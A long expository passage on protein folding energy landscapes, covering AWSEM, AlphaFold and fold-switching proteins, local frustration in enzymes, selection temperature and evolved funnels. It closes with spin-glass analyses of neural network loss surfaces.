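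| Weights (contact : hydrogen bond) | δE/ΔE | T_f/T_g |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 0 | 5.0 | none, since the native state is not the lowest |
| 0 : 1 | 6.0 | none, since the native state is not the lowest |
| 1 : 1 | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 : 1.8 | 7.8 | 1.6 |

For this chain, the lowest misfolded shapes have energies √(2S₀) ≈ 7 standard deviations below the average. Neither interaction alone can put the native state below them, but the two together can. If decoys with many contacts also tend to have many hydrogen bonds, with a correlation of 0.25, the two energies fluctuate together and the landscape becomes rougher. The best weights are then in the ratio 1 to 2.0, and T_f/T_g drops to 1.1.

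The formula is simple, but its result depends on the decoys. A real chain has far too many misfolded shapes to list, so making the native state lower in energy than every sampled decoy is not enough. Maximising δE/ΔE uses the sample only to estimate the average and spread of the decoy energies, from which the random energy model gives the energy of the lowest shapes outside the sample. In the procedure Schafer and colleagues describe, researchers first make crude decoys by shuffling the sequence along a fixed structure, and calculate a first set of weights. They then simulate chains with those weights, collect the misfolded shapes in which the chains get stuck, and refit, repeating until the weights stop changing. They also discard combinations of interactions that the decoys sample too poorly to estimate, and constrain how readily the chain collapses.

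Evidence for minimal frustration has to come from proteins outside the training set and from the weights themselves, because the fit is designed to produce funnels for the training proteins. The weights for burying each amino acid correlate with its measured preference for oil over water, even though no measured energies go into the fit. The contact weights are more complicated than a division into hydrophobic and polar types. The fitted tables need about ten independent components, whereas two are enough to reproduce an older, widely used table of contact energies.

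### AWSEM and its predictions

Several revisions of the model led to AWSEM (the associative memory, water mediated, structure and energy model). It represents each amino acid by three atoms and averages over the water. Memories now guide only short stretches of the chain. Contacts between amino acids far apart along the chain have fitted energies that depend on whether the two are buried or could have a water molecule between them. The researchers added this dependence after a simple contact energy failed to recognise water-rich interfaces between proteins.

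To predict a structure, the program simulates the chain while slowly lowering the temperature, a procedure called simulated annealing. The usual tests are the CASP experiments, in which groups predict structures that experimenters have solved but not yet published. In an early round, an ancestor of AWSEM produced one of the best predictions for a helical protein of about 70 amino acids. Its similarity to the true structure was Q = 0.38. Prentiss and colleagues equate a Q of 0.4 with an average error of about 5 ångströms, which is enough to recognise the fold but far from atomic detail. In *AWSEM-MD* (2012), Davtyan, Schafer and colleagues varied how much the program could use structures of related proteins. Adding a few to the memories helped only marginally, but when every memory came from a related protein, the predictions reached high resolution.

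By CASP13 in 2018, AWSEM-Suite had added two terms. One pulled the chain towards a related structure, if the program could find one, and the other towards contacts inferred from related sequences. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Protein Structure Prediction in CASP13 Using AWSEM-Suite*, report that AWSEM-Suite ranked eighth among automatic servers, both on targets without a usable template and on hard targets generally. They give scores for AWSEM-Suite and the Rosetta server, a leading rival, on 49 protein domains. Rosetta scored higher on 38 of them, including all 13 with easy templates, but AWSEM-Suite scored higher on 7 of the 20 without a template, so its physical energy function was most useful when no template was available.

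Because AWSEM assigns an energy to every shape, researchers can also use it to calculate free-energy profiles, look for misfolded states and change the temperature, which they cannot do with a program that only predicts structures. In one comparison, the designed protein Top7 had a more strongly funnelled landscape than the natural protein S6, and AWSEM also predicted Top7's structure better.

### AlphaFold

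Neural networks can represent much more flexible energy functions than a weighted sum can. *Energy-based models for atomic-resolution protein conformations* (2020) describes a network that learned an energy function for atoms directly from crystal structures, without expert-designed features. It came close to Rosetta's carefully tuned function at placing side chains on a known backbone.

DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 took a different approach and far outperformed every earlier system at CASP14 in 2020. Its input is the sequence and an alignment of related sequences, in which positions that mutate together probably touch. A series of layers called the Evoformer combines this information with a table of all pairs of amino acids, and a final module turns the result into atomic positions. Training adjusted about 93 million parameters to make its outputs match known structures. AlphaFold 3, released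 in 2024, also predicts how proteins bind to DNA, RNA and small molecules. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes ESMFold, which replaces the alignment with a language model trained on protein sequences and has predicted more than 600 million structures.

Parra, Komives and colleagues (2025), in *Frustration In Physiology And Molecular Medicine*, trace a line from the 1989 associative-memory model to AlphaFold. Both methods treat prediction as matching a sequence to a structure using known examples, but they have little else in common. AlphaFold is trained without simulated chains, decoys or T_f/T_g, and it outputs a structure rather than an energy. Bustamante and colleagues credit it with largely solving structure prediction, but object that it does not explain how proteins fold or why only some sequences do.

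Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022), in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, argued that AlphaFold had learned an energy function. Its accuracy drops considerably without an alignment of related sequences, which seems to count against their claim, since the sequence alone determines the native state of most proteins. They proposed that the alignment solves the search problem by placing the network near the right structure, and that a learned energy function guides the remaining steps. To test this, they gave AlphaFold candidate structures without any alignment and used its outputs to rank them. The rankings were as accurate as those from the best existing methods.

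This shows that AlphaFold's outputs contain information about which shapes suit a sequence. But ranking candidates is easier than predicting a structure from scratch, because the right answer is already among them. The scores are also not energies in kilocalories per mole, so they do not give the probability of each shape at a given temperature. In the same year, Carlos Outeiral, Daniel Nissley and Charlotte Deane tested whether the intermediate structures that AlphaFold 2 and other programs generate while making a prediction match experiments on folding. The intermediates contained some information about folding, but less than a trivial rule based on features such as chain length.

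*Neural spectroscopy of AlphaFold2 reveals encoded protein conformational landscapes* (2026) reports that systematically altering the weights of AlphaFold 2's Evoformer makes the network produce other shapes of the same protein. For ubiquitin, a small protein that cells attach to others as a label, these shapes were arranged in the same way as those on its known landscape. The network therefore stores more than one structure for each sequence. However, ubiquitin is one of the most thoroughly studied proteins, so the result may not extend to others, and a map of shapes does not include their relative free energies.

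### Proteins with two folds

Fold-switching proteins are a harder test. They change part of their structure, sometimes from helices to strands, when conditions in the cell change. According to *Evolving concepts of the protein universe*, a 2025 review, AlphaFold 2 missed 85 of 93 alternative structures, both with its default settings and with small random samples of the sequence alignment. It usually predicted the other structure of the same protein accurately and with confidence.

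Joseph Schafer and Lauren Porter tested whether the alignments lack evidence of the second structure, which could explain the networks' failures. They looked for pairs of positions that mutate together and found signals for both structures in every fold-switching protein with a large enough alignment. *Fold-switching proteins*, another review from 2025, adds that the networks fail even when these signals are clearly present in their input.

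When AlphaFold does find a second structure, it may be reproducing one from its training set. *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of some fold‐switched conformations* attributes some of its successes to this. *Large-scale predictions of alternative protein conformations by AlphaFold2-based sequence association* applies the idea in a method called CF-random, which outperformed earlier methods on fold-switching proteins. It uses what the network has learned about structures, in some cases apparently without the mutation signals. This is close to the associative recall of 1989, where the sequence selects a stored structure.

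The misses do not rule out a learned energy function. A fold switch often needs a trigger, such as a change in acidity or a binding partner, and without it the second structure may have a much higher free energy than the first. A network that ranked the two structures correctly would then return only the first. But an energy function should also change with the trigger, and AlphaFold 2 has no input for acidity or temperature.

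### Mutations and stability

Even a perfect prediction of the native structure can be misleading about a mutation's effect. If a protein is stable by 3 kilocalories per mole and a mutation destabilizes it by 4, about 84% of the mutant molecules are unfolded at room temperature, but the rest may have almost exactly the original structure. Predicting the structure of the folded molecules would not reveal the loss of stability.

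Some researchers estimate stability from networks trained on the reverse task, called inverse folding, which is to predict suitable amino acids for a given backbone. Let F be the folded structure, U the unfolded chain, s the original sequence and s′ the mutant. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that s is folded are

P(F|s)/P(U|s) = P(s|F)P(F) / [P(s|U)P(U)].

For the mutant, P(F) and P(U) are the same and cancel, so the mutation multiplies the odds by

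[P(s′|F)/P(s|F)] × [P(s|U)/P(s′|U)].

The network supplies the first factor. If it gives the original amino acid a probability of 0.4 at that position and the new one 0.02, and both are equally common in unfolded chains, the odds fall by a factor of 20, a loss of about 3 k_BT, or 1.8 kilocalories per mole. *Energy-Based Models for Predicting Mutational Effects on Proteins* (2025) applies similar reasoning to the binding of two proteins and adds a separate term for the energy of the structure.

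The probabilities are an imperfect guide to stability because they come from natural sequences, which evolution has also selected for function. A mutation in an enzyme's active site may look improbable and yet make the protein more stable. In 2025, Matteo Cagiada, Sergey Ovchinnikov and Kresten Lindorff-Larsen used an inverse-folding network to predict the total stability of small and medium-sized natural proteins, with a mean error of about 1.5 kilocalories per mole. That is accurate enough to be useful, but not to identify marginally stable proteins reliably.

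### Generating ensembles

A model of a landscape has to give the probability of every shape, folded or not. Diffusion models offer a way to do this. During training, researchers add random noise to protein structures and the network learns to remove it. The trained network turns pure noise into a different structure each time it runs. If it produces shapes with their equilibrium probabilities, the free-energy difference between two groups of shapes is k_BT times the logarithm of the ratio of the number of generated structures in each group.

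A diffusion model trained only on crystal structures cannot be expected to predict how often a protein takes each shape, because the structures in a database were not sampled at equilibrium. EigenFold, an early diffusion model, performed poorly on fold-switching proteins. BioEmu, published by a Microsoft team in 2025, was also trained on more than 200 milliseconds of simulated motion and on measured stabilities. It predicts free-energy differences to within about 1 kilocalorie per mole. An error of that size changes the ratio of two populations about fivefold, so the predictions can still distinguish a major state from a rare one. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction*, a review from January 2026, concludes that deep-learning models in general still often struggle to predict the ensembles of such proteins and tend to return a single dominant shape.

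Even a perfect generator of equilibrium shapes would leave out much of what folding theory is about. A protein that folds in one second has a barrier of about 18 RT, so the generator would produce a shape at the top of the barrier about once for every 66 million unfolded ones. More fundamentally, equilibrium probabilities do not determine how fast a system moves. Simulated liquids, for example, can have the same probabilities with and without particle swaps but move at very different speeds. A diffusion model's denoising steps are a method of calculation and need not resemble the steps by which a chain folds.

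Researchers are now trying to predict the intermediate steps as well. Liwei Chang and Alberto Perez (2026) use AlphaFold 2 to estimate folding pathways from the sequence, and *Predicting protein structures at any folding stage from sequence* (2026) extends structure prediction to partly folded chains. Success would not necessarily show that a network has information about misfolded shapes. Gō-type models often succeed with native contacts alone, so a network that has learned only native structures could too. Proteins such as Im7, in which specific non-native contacts affect folding, would be a harder test. In June 2026, Wesołowski still counted folding pathways and their rates as a major challenge.

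## Local frustration and the evolution of funnels, 1997 to 2026

The ratio T_f/T_g describes a whole protein, so a chain with a ratio of 1.6 can still contain contacts that destabilize its native state, provided that the others compensate. An energy function that works for any sequence lets researchers find these contacts one at a time, and many of them lie in the parts of a protein that carry out its function. Simulations of evolution suggest that selection for function may have made proteins minimally frustrated.

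### Scoring a single contact

Ferreiro, Hegler and colleagues (2007), in *Localizing frustration in native proteins and protein assemblies*, start from a native structure and choose two amino acids that touch. They replace this pair with another while the rest of the protein stays as it is. There are 20 × 20 − 1 = 399 possible replacements, and each altered protein is a decoy. They draw 1,000 decoys per contact, using each amino acid as often as it occurs in that protein, and calculate the total energy of each with a forerunner of AWSEM. The frustration index of the contact is

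F = (average decoy energy − native energy)/σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the decoy energies. Suppose that the decoys of one contact average −200 kilocalories per mole, with σ = 2. A native energy of −203 gives an index of 1.5, and a native energy of −197 gives −1.5.

A contact with an index of 0.78 or more is minimally frustrated, one below −1 is highly frustrated, and anything in between is neutral. If the decoy energies follow a bell curve, a native pair at 0.78 is more stable than 78% of its replacements, and one at −1 is less stable than 84% of them. The upper cut-off comes from folding theory:

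- At the folding temperature, the energy gained by folding balances the entropy lost, so δE = T_f S.
- As in the random energy model, ΔE = T_g√(2S).
- Dividing the two gives δE/ΔE = (T_f/T_g)√(S/2).
- Each amino acid loses an entropy of about 0.6 on folding (with k_B = 1), so S is 1.2 for a pair. The least demanding case, T_f = T_g, then gives √0.6, or about 0.78.

This derivation leaves out the stability that misfolded shapes gain from having low energies by chance. The formula for a whole protein includes it, and using that formula would double the cut-off to about 1.55. Keeping the simpler formula but setting T_f/T_g to 1.6 gives 1.24, and Ferreiro and colleagues report that this change altered their results only slightly. The lower cut-off of −1 is a convention. *Localization of Energetic Frustration in Proteins* (Guzovsky, Schafer and colleagues, 2018) describes both values as useful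 but not unique. In their 2013 review, Ferreiro and colleagues acknowledge that the local version of frustration is not rigorous, but justify it by the insights it has given.

This index is called mutational because it compares the native pair with the pairs that mutations could put in its place. A configurational index also randomises the distance between the two amino acids and how deeply they lie in the protein. It compares the native contact with those the chain might form in other compact shapes, so it is better suited to studying folding and motion.

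### Where the frustrated contacts are

Ferreiro and colleagues scored every contact in 314 single-chain protein domains. The bottom row of the table shows the shares expected if each native pair were drawn at random from its own decoys and the decoy energies followed a bell curve.

| Contacts | Minimally frustrated | Neutral | Highly frustrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, mutational index | 48% | 46% | 6% |
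| Through a water molecule, mutational index | 26% | 61% | 13% |
| All, mutational index | about 40% | about 50% | about 10% |
| All, configurational index | 35% | 55% | 10% |
| Random draws | 22% | 62% | 16% |

Minimally frustrated contacts are thus nearly twice as common as expected by chance, and highly frustrated ones are about a third less common. Water-mediated contacts are close to random. The excess of minimally frustrated contacts is weak evidence for minimal frustration, because the energy function was fitted in a way that already favours native structures.

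The positions of the frustrated contacts are more informative, because the fit used no information about what each protein does. Minimally frustrated contacts form a connected network through the interior, while highly frustrated ones cluster on the surface, often near where proteins bind one another. Ferreiro and colleagues compared proteins alone and in pairs, and found that binding made about 25% of the contacts near the binding site less frustrated, typically by 1.5 units, and about 7% more frustrated. A change of 1.5 takes a contact from −1, the edge of the highly frustrated class, to a neutral 0.5.

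Parra and colleagues describe frustration caused by electrical repulsion in NFκB, a protein that switches on genes for immunity and cell growth by gripping DNA between two of its domains. These domains and the linkers that hold them carry positive charges, which attract the protein to negatively charged DNA but repel each other until the DNA comes between them. Even on DNA, the linkers stay partly frustrated and the domains keep moving, which may help an inhibitor remove NFκB.

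Not every frustrated contact has a function. Ankyrin repeat proteins consist of similar units stacked in a row. *Structural and Energetic Characterization of the Ankyrin Repeat Protein Family* reports that their binding sites are rich in highly frustrated contacts, but so are the units at the two ends and the places where evolution has inserted or deleted amino acids. Ferreiro and colleagues also found frustrated patches away from any known binding site. They suggest that these patches may bind partners not yet identified, but almost any patch could be explained that way.

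Comparing related proteins is a better check, because accidental conflicts should differ among them. A tool called FrustraEvo identifies positions that stay frustrated across a protein family. In the alpha chains of haemoglobin, it finds 12 highly frustrated positions, several of which touch the molecule's other chains.

### Frustration in enzymes

An enzyme has to hold particular amino acids in place to carry out a reaction, whether or not they suit the structure around them. In 2019 Maria Freiberger and colleagues scored about a thousand enzymes with known catalytic sites. The sites were often highly frustrated, whatever the enzyme's shape or the type of reaction, and were usually surrounded by a shell of more weakly frustrated contacts. *Frustration, dynamics and catalysis* (Parra and Ferreiro, 2025) cites a more recent study of hundreds of enzymes that used a different energy function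 and also found catalytic sites in regions of weak stability. The pattern is therefore unlikely to be an artefact of AWSEM.

Laboratory experiments also support a conflict between stability and function. Mutations usually make a protein less stable, but mutations at a catalytic site often make it more stable and less active. A redesign of TEV protease, an enzyme that cuts proteins, shows that the conflict extends beyond the catalytic site. When researchers used an inverse-folding network to choose the whole sequence, the new proteins were more stable and cells made more of them, but they had no catalytic activity. To keep the activity, the researchers had to leave the catalytic amino acids and at least half of the most conserved positions elsewhere unchanged. Some of the resulting proteins were up to 26 times as efficient as the natural enzyme, so natural TEV protease is not the best possible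 compromise between stability and function.

Frustration may also help enzymes to move. Parra and colleagues describe measurements on thrombin, an enzyme that makes blood clot. The regions with many frustrated contacts matched those that move slowly, but not those that move within nanoseconds. Catalysis takes milliseconds to seconds, so the slow motions are the relevant ones.

Parra and Ferreiro argue that evolution tunes frustration to an intermediate level, because too little would prevent the motions an enzyme needs and too much would swamp them with useless ones. In simulations of shikimate kinase, an enzyme that bacteria and plants use to make some amino acids, mutating one arginine near the active site increased the frustration around it, and experiments showed that the same mutations made the enzyme less efficient. The idea is plausible but hard to test, because a loss of activity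 after either an increase or a decrease in frustration would fit it. A proper test would require predicting the best level beforehand, which Parra and Ferreiro acknowledge no quantitative theory can yet do.

Some recent work uses "frustration" more loosely. The enzyme adenylate kinase turns ATP, the cell's energy carrier, into ADP and has to release its product before starting again. In simulations, the barrier to opening fell from about 20 to 13 kilocalories per mole when a new ATP molecule arrived before the old ADP had left. If nothing else changed, this would speed up opening about 100,000-fold. The conflict here is between two small molecules that compete for space and repel each other, rather than between the interactions that fold the protein.

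### Disordered proteins and disease

Some proteins have so much frustration that they have no single folded shape. Gianni, Freiberger and colleagues (2021), in *Fuzziness and Frustration in the Energy Landscape of Protein Folding*, describe how such proteins fold when they bind a partner, sometimes into different shapes with different partners. Binding reduces their frustration but often leaves some, which may let one protein bind several others. They also connect frustration at binding sites to traps in folding. For example, the bacterial protein Im7, whose non-native contacts Gō-type models miss, has to bind a toxin quickly as well as fold.

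Parra and colleagues propose that some mutations cause disease by changing the pattern of frustrated contacts. They also describe a theory that chaperones, proteins that help others fold, recognise frustrated sites rather than particular sequences, which would explain how one chaperone can help many proteins.

One enzyme of SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, has highly frustrated amino acids where it binds the human protein ISG15. Parra and Ferreiro report that these amino acids appeared recently in the virus's family, and suggest that they may have changed which human proteins the enzyme attacks. *Frustration Landscapes of Broadly Neutralizing SARS-CoV-2 Spike Antibodies* (2026) applies both indices to antibodies against the virus, to explain why the virus can escape some of them but not others. These studies identify places where a mutation might matter, but they do not show that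 frustration causes disease.

### The selection temperature

If evolution selected proteins to be minimally frustrated, the protein sequences of living organisms should contain a record of that selection. In 2014, Faruck Morcos, José Onuchic, Peter Wolynes and colleagues measured its strength. They treated evolution as a system in equilibrium at a selection temperature, T_sel, where the probability of a sequence is proportional to exp(−E/k_BT_sel) and E is the energy of its native state. A lower T_sel means that evolution has favoured stable sequences more strongly, while at a very high T_sel all sequences would be equally common.

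The selection temperature, T_sel, comes from combining two independent calculations. Direct coupling analysis, a statistical model of thousands of related sequences, estimates how probable each sequence is, and AWSEM estimates the sequence's energy in the native structure. If a mutation raises the energy by 2 kilocalories per mole and makes a sequence 100 times less probable, then k_BT_sel is 2/ln 100 = 0.43 kilocalories per mole, and T_sel is about 220 K.

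The selection temperature can be related to the funnel through the random energy model:

- The energies of random sequences in the native structure follow a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation ΔE, assumed equal to the roughness of a single chain's landscape.
- Weighting these sequences by exp(−E/T_sel), with k_B = 1, lowers their average energy by ΔE²/T_sel. This is the depth δE of the native state.
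- As before, ΔE² = 2S₀T_g² and δE = S₀(T_f + T_g²/T_f).
- Combining these gives T_f/T_g = √(2T_f/T_sel − 1).

The ratio of folding temperature to glass temperature, T_f/T_g, is 1 when the selection temperature T_sel equals T_f, and rises above 1 only when T_sel is lower. For a protein with a T_f of 330 K, a T_sel of 220 K gives a ratio of 1.4.

R&D World's *From eons to seconds, proteins exploit the same forces* (2014) reports that, as minimal frustration requires, the selection temperature was below the folding temperature in all eight protein families studied, each with more than 4,500 known sequences. Jaafari, Schafer and colleagues, in *Characterizing Evolutionary and Physical Energy Landscapes of Evolving, Devolving, and Random Sequences*, extended the calculation to more proteins and again found selection temperatures below those at which organisms live. They also examined pseudogenes,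 former protein genes that have collected random mutations. The proteins they would encode are less stable the more the genes have decayed, as expected if selection maintains the funnel.

The method treats every preference in the sequences as a preference for low folding energy, although many positions matter for function. It therefore measures how strongly evolution has shaped the landscape but does not identify what evolution selected for.

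### Selecting for function alone

Natural selection acts on what a protein does, so folding well does not by itself benefit an organism. In *Funnel-like protein energy landscapes emerge from functional evolution under thermal fluctuations*, Maruyama and Kikuchi (2026) credit Saito, Sasai and Yomo with first asking, in 1997, whether selection for function is enough to produce a funnel. Saito and colleagues simulated the evolution of a protein model resembling a spin glass, selecting only for the arrangement of a small active site. As the site improved, one configuration of the whole model came to dominate, and the energy gap between it and the others grew.

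Sakata, Hukushima and Kaneko (2008), in *Funnel landscape and mutational robustness as a result of evolution*, showed that heat matters to this process. Their model has 15 spins, each interacting with all the others, and the interactions Jᵢⱼ, each +1 or −1, play the part of genes. Fitness is the probability that three chosen spins, the target, all point the same way in equilibrium. The interactions mutate and compete under selection, and the outcome depends on the temperature of the spins while this happens:

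- At low temperature, the target spins align in equilibrium, but the interactions remain frustrated. Starting from a random state, the spins often get stuck before they reach the target.
- At intermediate temperature, frustration disappears around the target, though it usually remains among the other spins. The system then reaches the target quickly from any start.
- At high temperature, thermal motion is too strong for any set of interactions to hold the target in place.

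Interactions that evolved at intermediate temperature also tolerated mutations. Their fitness stayed the same until the share of reversed interactions passed a threshold, while the fitness of interactions that evolved at low temperature fell rapidly. The model has a funnel in the sense that matters for dynamics, but it has no chain, so it lacks the loops and collisions that restrict a protein.

### Evolving chains on a lattice

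Maruyama and Kikuchi supplied the chain. Their proteins have 20 units on a square lattice, in two dimensions, with two hydrophobic and two polar kinds of unit. Contact energies run from −3.5 between two units of the more hydrophobic kind to 0 between two units of one polar kind. The active site is a small motif, two exposed polar units supported by a hydrophobic pair, which may form anywhere along the chain. The fitness of a sequence is the probability that its chain contains the motif at temperature T,

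f(T) = Σ φ(C) exp(−E(C)/T) / Σ exp(−E(C)/T),

where the sums run over shapes C and φ is 1 if the shape contains the motif and 0 if not. Temperature is in the same units as the energies. Nothing in this formula rewards a stable fold or a funnel.

Because the chain is short, a computer can list its compact shapes and calculate the fitness exactly. Maruyama and Kikuchi sampled sequences evenly across the range of fitness, which let them study the fittest sequences even where these are extremely rare.

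| | T = 0.1 | T = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Sequences with high fitness | Common | Very rare |
| Highest fitness | Close to 1 | 0.76 |
| Distinct native structures | 187, among 200 sequences with fitness just under 0.9 | 4, among the 500 best sequences |
| Energy as native contacts form | No consistent trend | Falls overall |
| Free energy | Rugged, and different for each sequence | Two minima with a barrier between them |

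In the results for a temperature of 1.0, a sequence and its reverse count as one, since the lattice model treats them alike. The four structures at this temperature account for 243, 170, 25 and 62 sequences. The first three are essentially the same fold with the chain shifted along it, so there are really only two folds. At a temperature of 1.4, no sequence reached a fitness much above 0.4.

A small calculation shows why temperature makes such a difference. Suppose the lowest-energy shape of a chain contains the motif, and ten shapes without it lie 0.5 higher in energy. At T = 0.1, each of these has a weight of exp(−5), or 0.007, so the fitness is 1/1.07, or 94%. At T = 1.0, each has a weight of 0.61, and the fitness drops to 14%. For a fitness of 75% at that temperature, the ten competitors would have to lie about 3.4 above the functional shape. Selection at T = 1.0 therefore creates a stability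 gap, which is hardly needed at T = 0.1.

The best sequence at T = 1.0 has a folding temperature of about 1.23, so it evolved at about 80% of the temperature at which it unfolds. Real proteins usually function even closer to their melting temperatures. A temperature of 0.1 is 8% of that folding temperature, or about 27 K for a protein that melts at 330 K. The low-temperature results are best read as a control that shows what selection for function does when there is almost no thermal motion. Maruyama and Kikuchi report only three temperatures, so they do not locate the temperature at which funnels begin to appear.

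They also checked whether ordinary evolution can reach the good sequences. In each of 40 runs at T = 1.0, a population of 1,000 random sequences mutated and competed for 1,000 generations. Two runs found the best known sequence, while the rest levelled off, most at lower fitness. Natural selection in the model can therefore produce a funnel, but populations evolving by single mutations often get stuck before reaching one.

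Several features of the model limit what we can conclude about real proteins. A chain of 20 units in two dimensions can take far fewer shapes than a protein, and it has no helices or strands. This may partly explain why so few folds survive at T = 1.0, although the variety at T = 0.1 shows that many others were available. Maruyama and Kikuchi tried only one motif, and they suggest testing longer three-dimensional chains and other active sites next. They also inferred the funnels from lists of energies and did not simulate folding, so they did not observe whether the chains fold quickly.

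### Evidence from real proteins

The result is more believable because many proteins can bind their targets only when folded. A mutation that stabilises the fold therefore also increases binding. According to *Protein folding and binding can emerge as evolutionary spandrels through structural coupling* (2014), this link between folding and binding lets either property arise as a by-product of selection for the other.

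In *De Novo Evolutionary Emergence of a Symmetrical Protein*, Smock, Yadid and colleagues (2016) found the same link in the laboratory as in the simulations. They reconstructed ancestors of the β-propellers, proteins built from similar blades arranged in a ring. The reconstructed ancestor was a piece of 47 amino acids, and five copies of it assembled into a protein that binds sugars. Duplicating the piece step by step produced a single chain that also binds sugars. Throughout this process, more efficient folding was the main cause of better function. However, the experiment followed only one family of proteins and began with a piece that could already assemble.

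## The loss surfaces of neural networks as landscapes, 2014 to 2026

In the simulations of evolving proteins, mutations reshape the landscape on which each chain folds, whereas a neural network's data and design fix its loss surface, and training changes only the weights. In the 1980s and 1990s small networks often trained unreliably, and many researchers expected gradient descent to stop in poor local minima. But larger networks trained well, and from 2014 researchers looked to spin glasses and molecules for an explanation.

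### Saddles instead of poor minima

The index of a stationary point is the share of directions in which the surface curves downwards. On random landscapes such as the spherical p-spin model's, the index rises with height, so nearly all stationary points far above the lowest level are saddles.

Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, tested whether real loss surfaces behave the same way. They trained small networks on images of digits and everyday objects, shrunk to 10 × 10 pixels, and searched for stationary points, mostly near the paths training had taken. The error at these points rose with their index, as it does for random functions. But the curvatures did not follow the semicircular distribution of the p-spin model. Many were close to zero, so the stationary points lay on nearly flat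 plateaus.

Gradient descent slows on the plateaus around saddle points. Along a direction with downward curvature c, each step multiplies the distance from the saddle by 1 + ηc, where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.1 and c = 1, the distance grows a thousandfold in about 70 steps. With c = 0.001, it takes about 69,000 steps, during which training seems to have reached a minimum.

Newton's method removes the delay by dividing the slope in each direction by the curvature, but a negative curvature reverses the step, so the method moves towards saddles. Dauphin and colleagues divided by the curvature's absolute value instead. On a network with seven hidden layers that compresses and reconstructs images of digits, stochastic gradient descent had stalled at an error of 1.0. The new method lowered the error to 0.57, below the previous record of 0.69. Rescaling also helps when upward curvatures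 differ greatly, so the gain alone does not show that training had stalled at a saddle. But when training stalled in a second network, a version of Newton's method that rescales without following downward curvature made little progress, which supports the saddle explanation.

### From a network to a p-spin energy

Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014), in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, offered a theoretical reason for the resemblance to random functions. They considered a network with one output and H layers of weights, built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU passes on its total input if that is positive and otherwise outputs zero. The network's output is therefore a sum over paths from an input to the output,

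Y = q Σ X A w₁w₂…w_H,

where X is the input at the start of the path, the w's are the weights along it, and A is 1 if every unit on the path is active and 0 if not. The constant q only sets the scale. A network with 100 inputs, 25 hidden units and one output has H = 2, with 2,500 paths and 2,525 weights.

This resembles a p-spin energy, in which each term multiplies a random number by p spins. Choromanska and colleagues needed several assumptions to make the two identical.

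| Assumption | In a real network |
|---|---|
| Each path has its own input, an independent Gaussian number | All paths from one input share its value |
| Every path is active with the same probability, independently of the inputs | The inputs and weights determine which units are active |
| A small set of distinct weights can replace the full set | Partly true, since many weights are redundant |
| Every product of H of these distinct weights occurs about equally often | Each product takes one weight from each layer, so without shared values most combinations never occur |
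| The squares of the weights have a fixed sum | Training can change the sum |
| With the hinge loss, chance determines which examples count | An example counts if the network gets it wrong or is not confident enough |

The hinge loss is zero for an example that the network classifies correctly by a sufficient margin. With these assumptions, the loss becomes, apart from constants,

L = Λ^(−(H−1)/2) Σ X w w … w,

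where Λ is the number of distinct weights and the sum runs over all ordered choices of H of them. This is the spherical p-spin energy with p = H. The weights take the place of the spins, and the data supply the random interactions. Λ has to equal the H-th root of the number of paths, which is 50 in the example, so 50 distinct values must stand in for 2,525 weights.

Mathematicians had already counted the stationary points of this energy. For H = 3 and Λ = 1,000, their formula gives roughly 10¹⁵⁰ stationary points, but only about half a million lie below the threshold energy, and almost all of those are minima. Their energies are within 1.5% of the lowest energy. Choromanska and colleagues conjectured that stochastic gradient descent ends in this band, where nearly all the minima are about equally good. They argued that there is little point in trying to reach the lowest minimum, which would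 require crossing barriers that grow with Λ.

They tested the idea by training 1,000 networks of each of five sizes, from 25 to 500 hidden units, on small images of digits. The rescaled final losses varied less in larger networks, as they did in simulated spin glasses. The correlation between training loss and test loss fell from 0.76 in the smallest networks to 0.41 in the largest, so a slightly lower training loss is a weaker predictor of performance on new images in larger networks.

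These results fit the theory but are weak evidence for it, because many mechanisms could make large networks end at similar losses. The test networks also had a single hidden layer, so H was 2, and the spherical model with p = 2 has only two minima. The theory therefore predicts no band of many minima for those networks.

### What the mapping leaves out

Choromanska, LeCun and Ben Arous (2015), in *Open Problem*, called the assumptions "possibly unrealistic" and asked which of them others could remove. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, pointed out that the correct answers drop out of the mapping's final formula, so the landscape is the same whatever the network is supposed to learn. The ReLUs drop out too, because averaging over random paths turns them into a constant factor.

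The mapped landscape is like that of a random protein sequence. Its low-energy states arise only by chance, and none corresponds to a native state that the data single out. The landscape can explain why gradient descent reaches a low training loss, but not why the trained network also works on new examples.

Kawaguchi kept only the assumption that paths are active at random, with equal probability and independently of the inputs and weights. The averaged network is then linear in its inputs, but its loss is still a complicated function of the weights. He proved that, under mild conditions on the data, every local minimum of this loss is a global minimum and every other stationary point is a saddle.

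He also found that depth makes some saddles harder to leave. For a chain of two weights trained to make their product 1, the loss is ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², and the surface curves downwards in one direction where both weights are zero. For three weights, the loss is ½(w₁w₂w₃ − 1)², and the surface has no curvature in any direction where all the weights are zero, so a method that relies on downward curvature to escape has none to use.

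A linear network has no local minima worse than its global minimum partly because it can represent only linear functions. If the best linear fit is poor, every minimum fits the data equally poorly. The theorem therefore doesn't settle whether ReLU networks that compute nonlinear functions have worse local minima, and Kawaguchi acknowledged the gap between his theory and practice.

*The Loss Surface of Residual Networks* (2016) extends the mapping to networks whose shortcuts let signals skip layers. Because paths through these networks differ in length, the result is a spin glass with interactions of several orders. In such mixed models the threshold no longer sharply separates saddles from minima, so the argument for a narrow band of minima is weaker. *On the energy landscape of deep networks* (2015) derives a p-spin energy from a sparse network with random weights, but its labels are random,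 so the network has no structure to learn either. In *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions* (2020), Baskerville, Keating and colleagues removed the restriction to ReLUs and reported both strengths and weaknesses of the spin-glass approach.

According to *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (2023), later work mostly stopped deriving explicit links between networks and spin glasses and used spin-glass-like functions as a manageable setting for studying gradient descent. This sounder use of the model shows that gradient descent can reach a good minimum on a surface with exponentially many minima, so their number alone is not a reason to expect training to fail.

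### Finding the minima one by one

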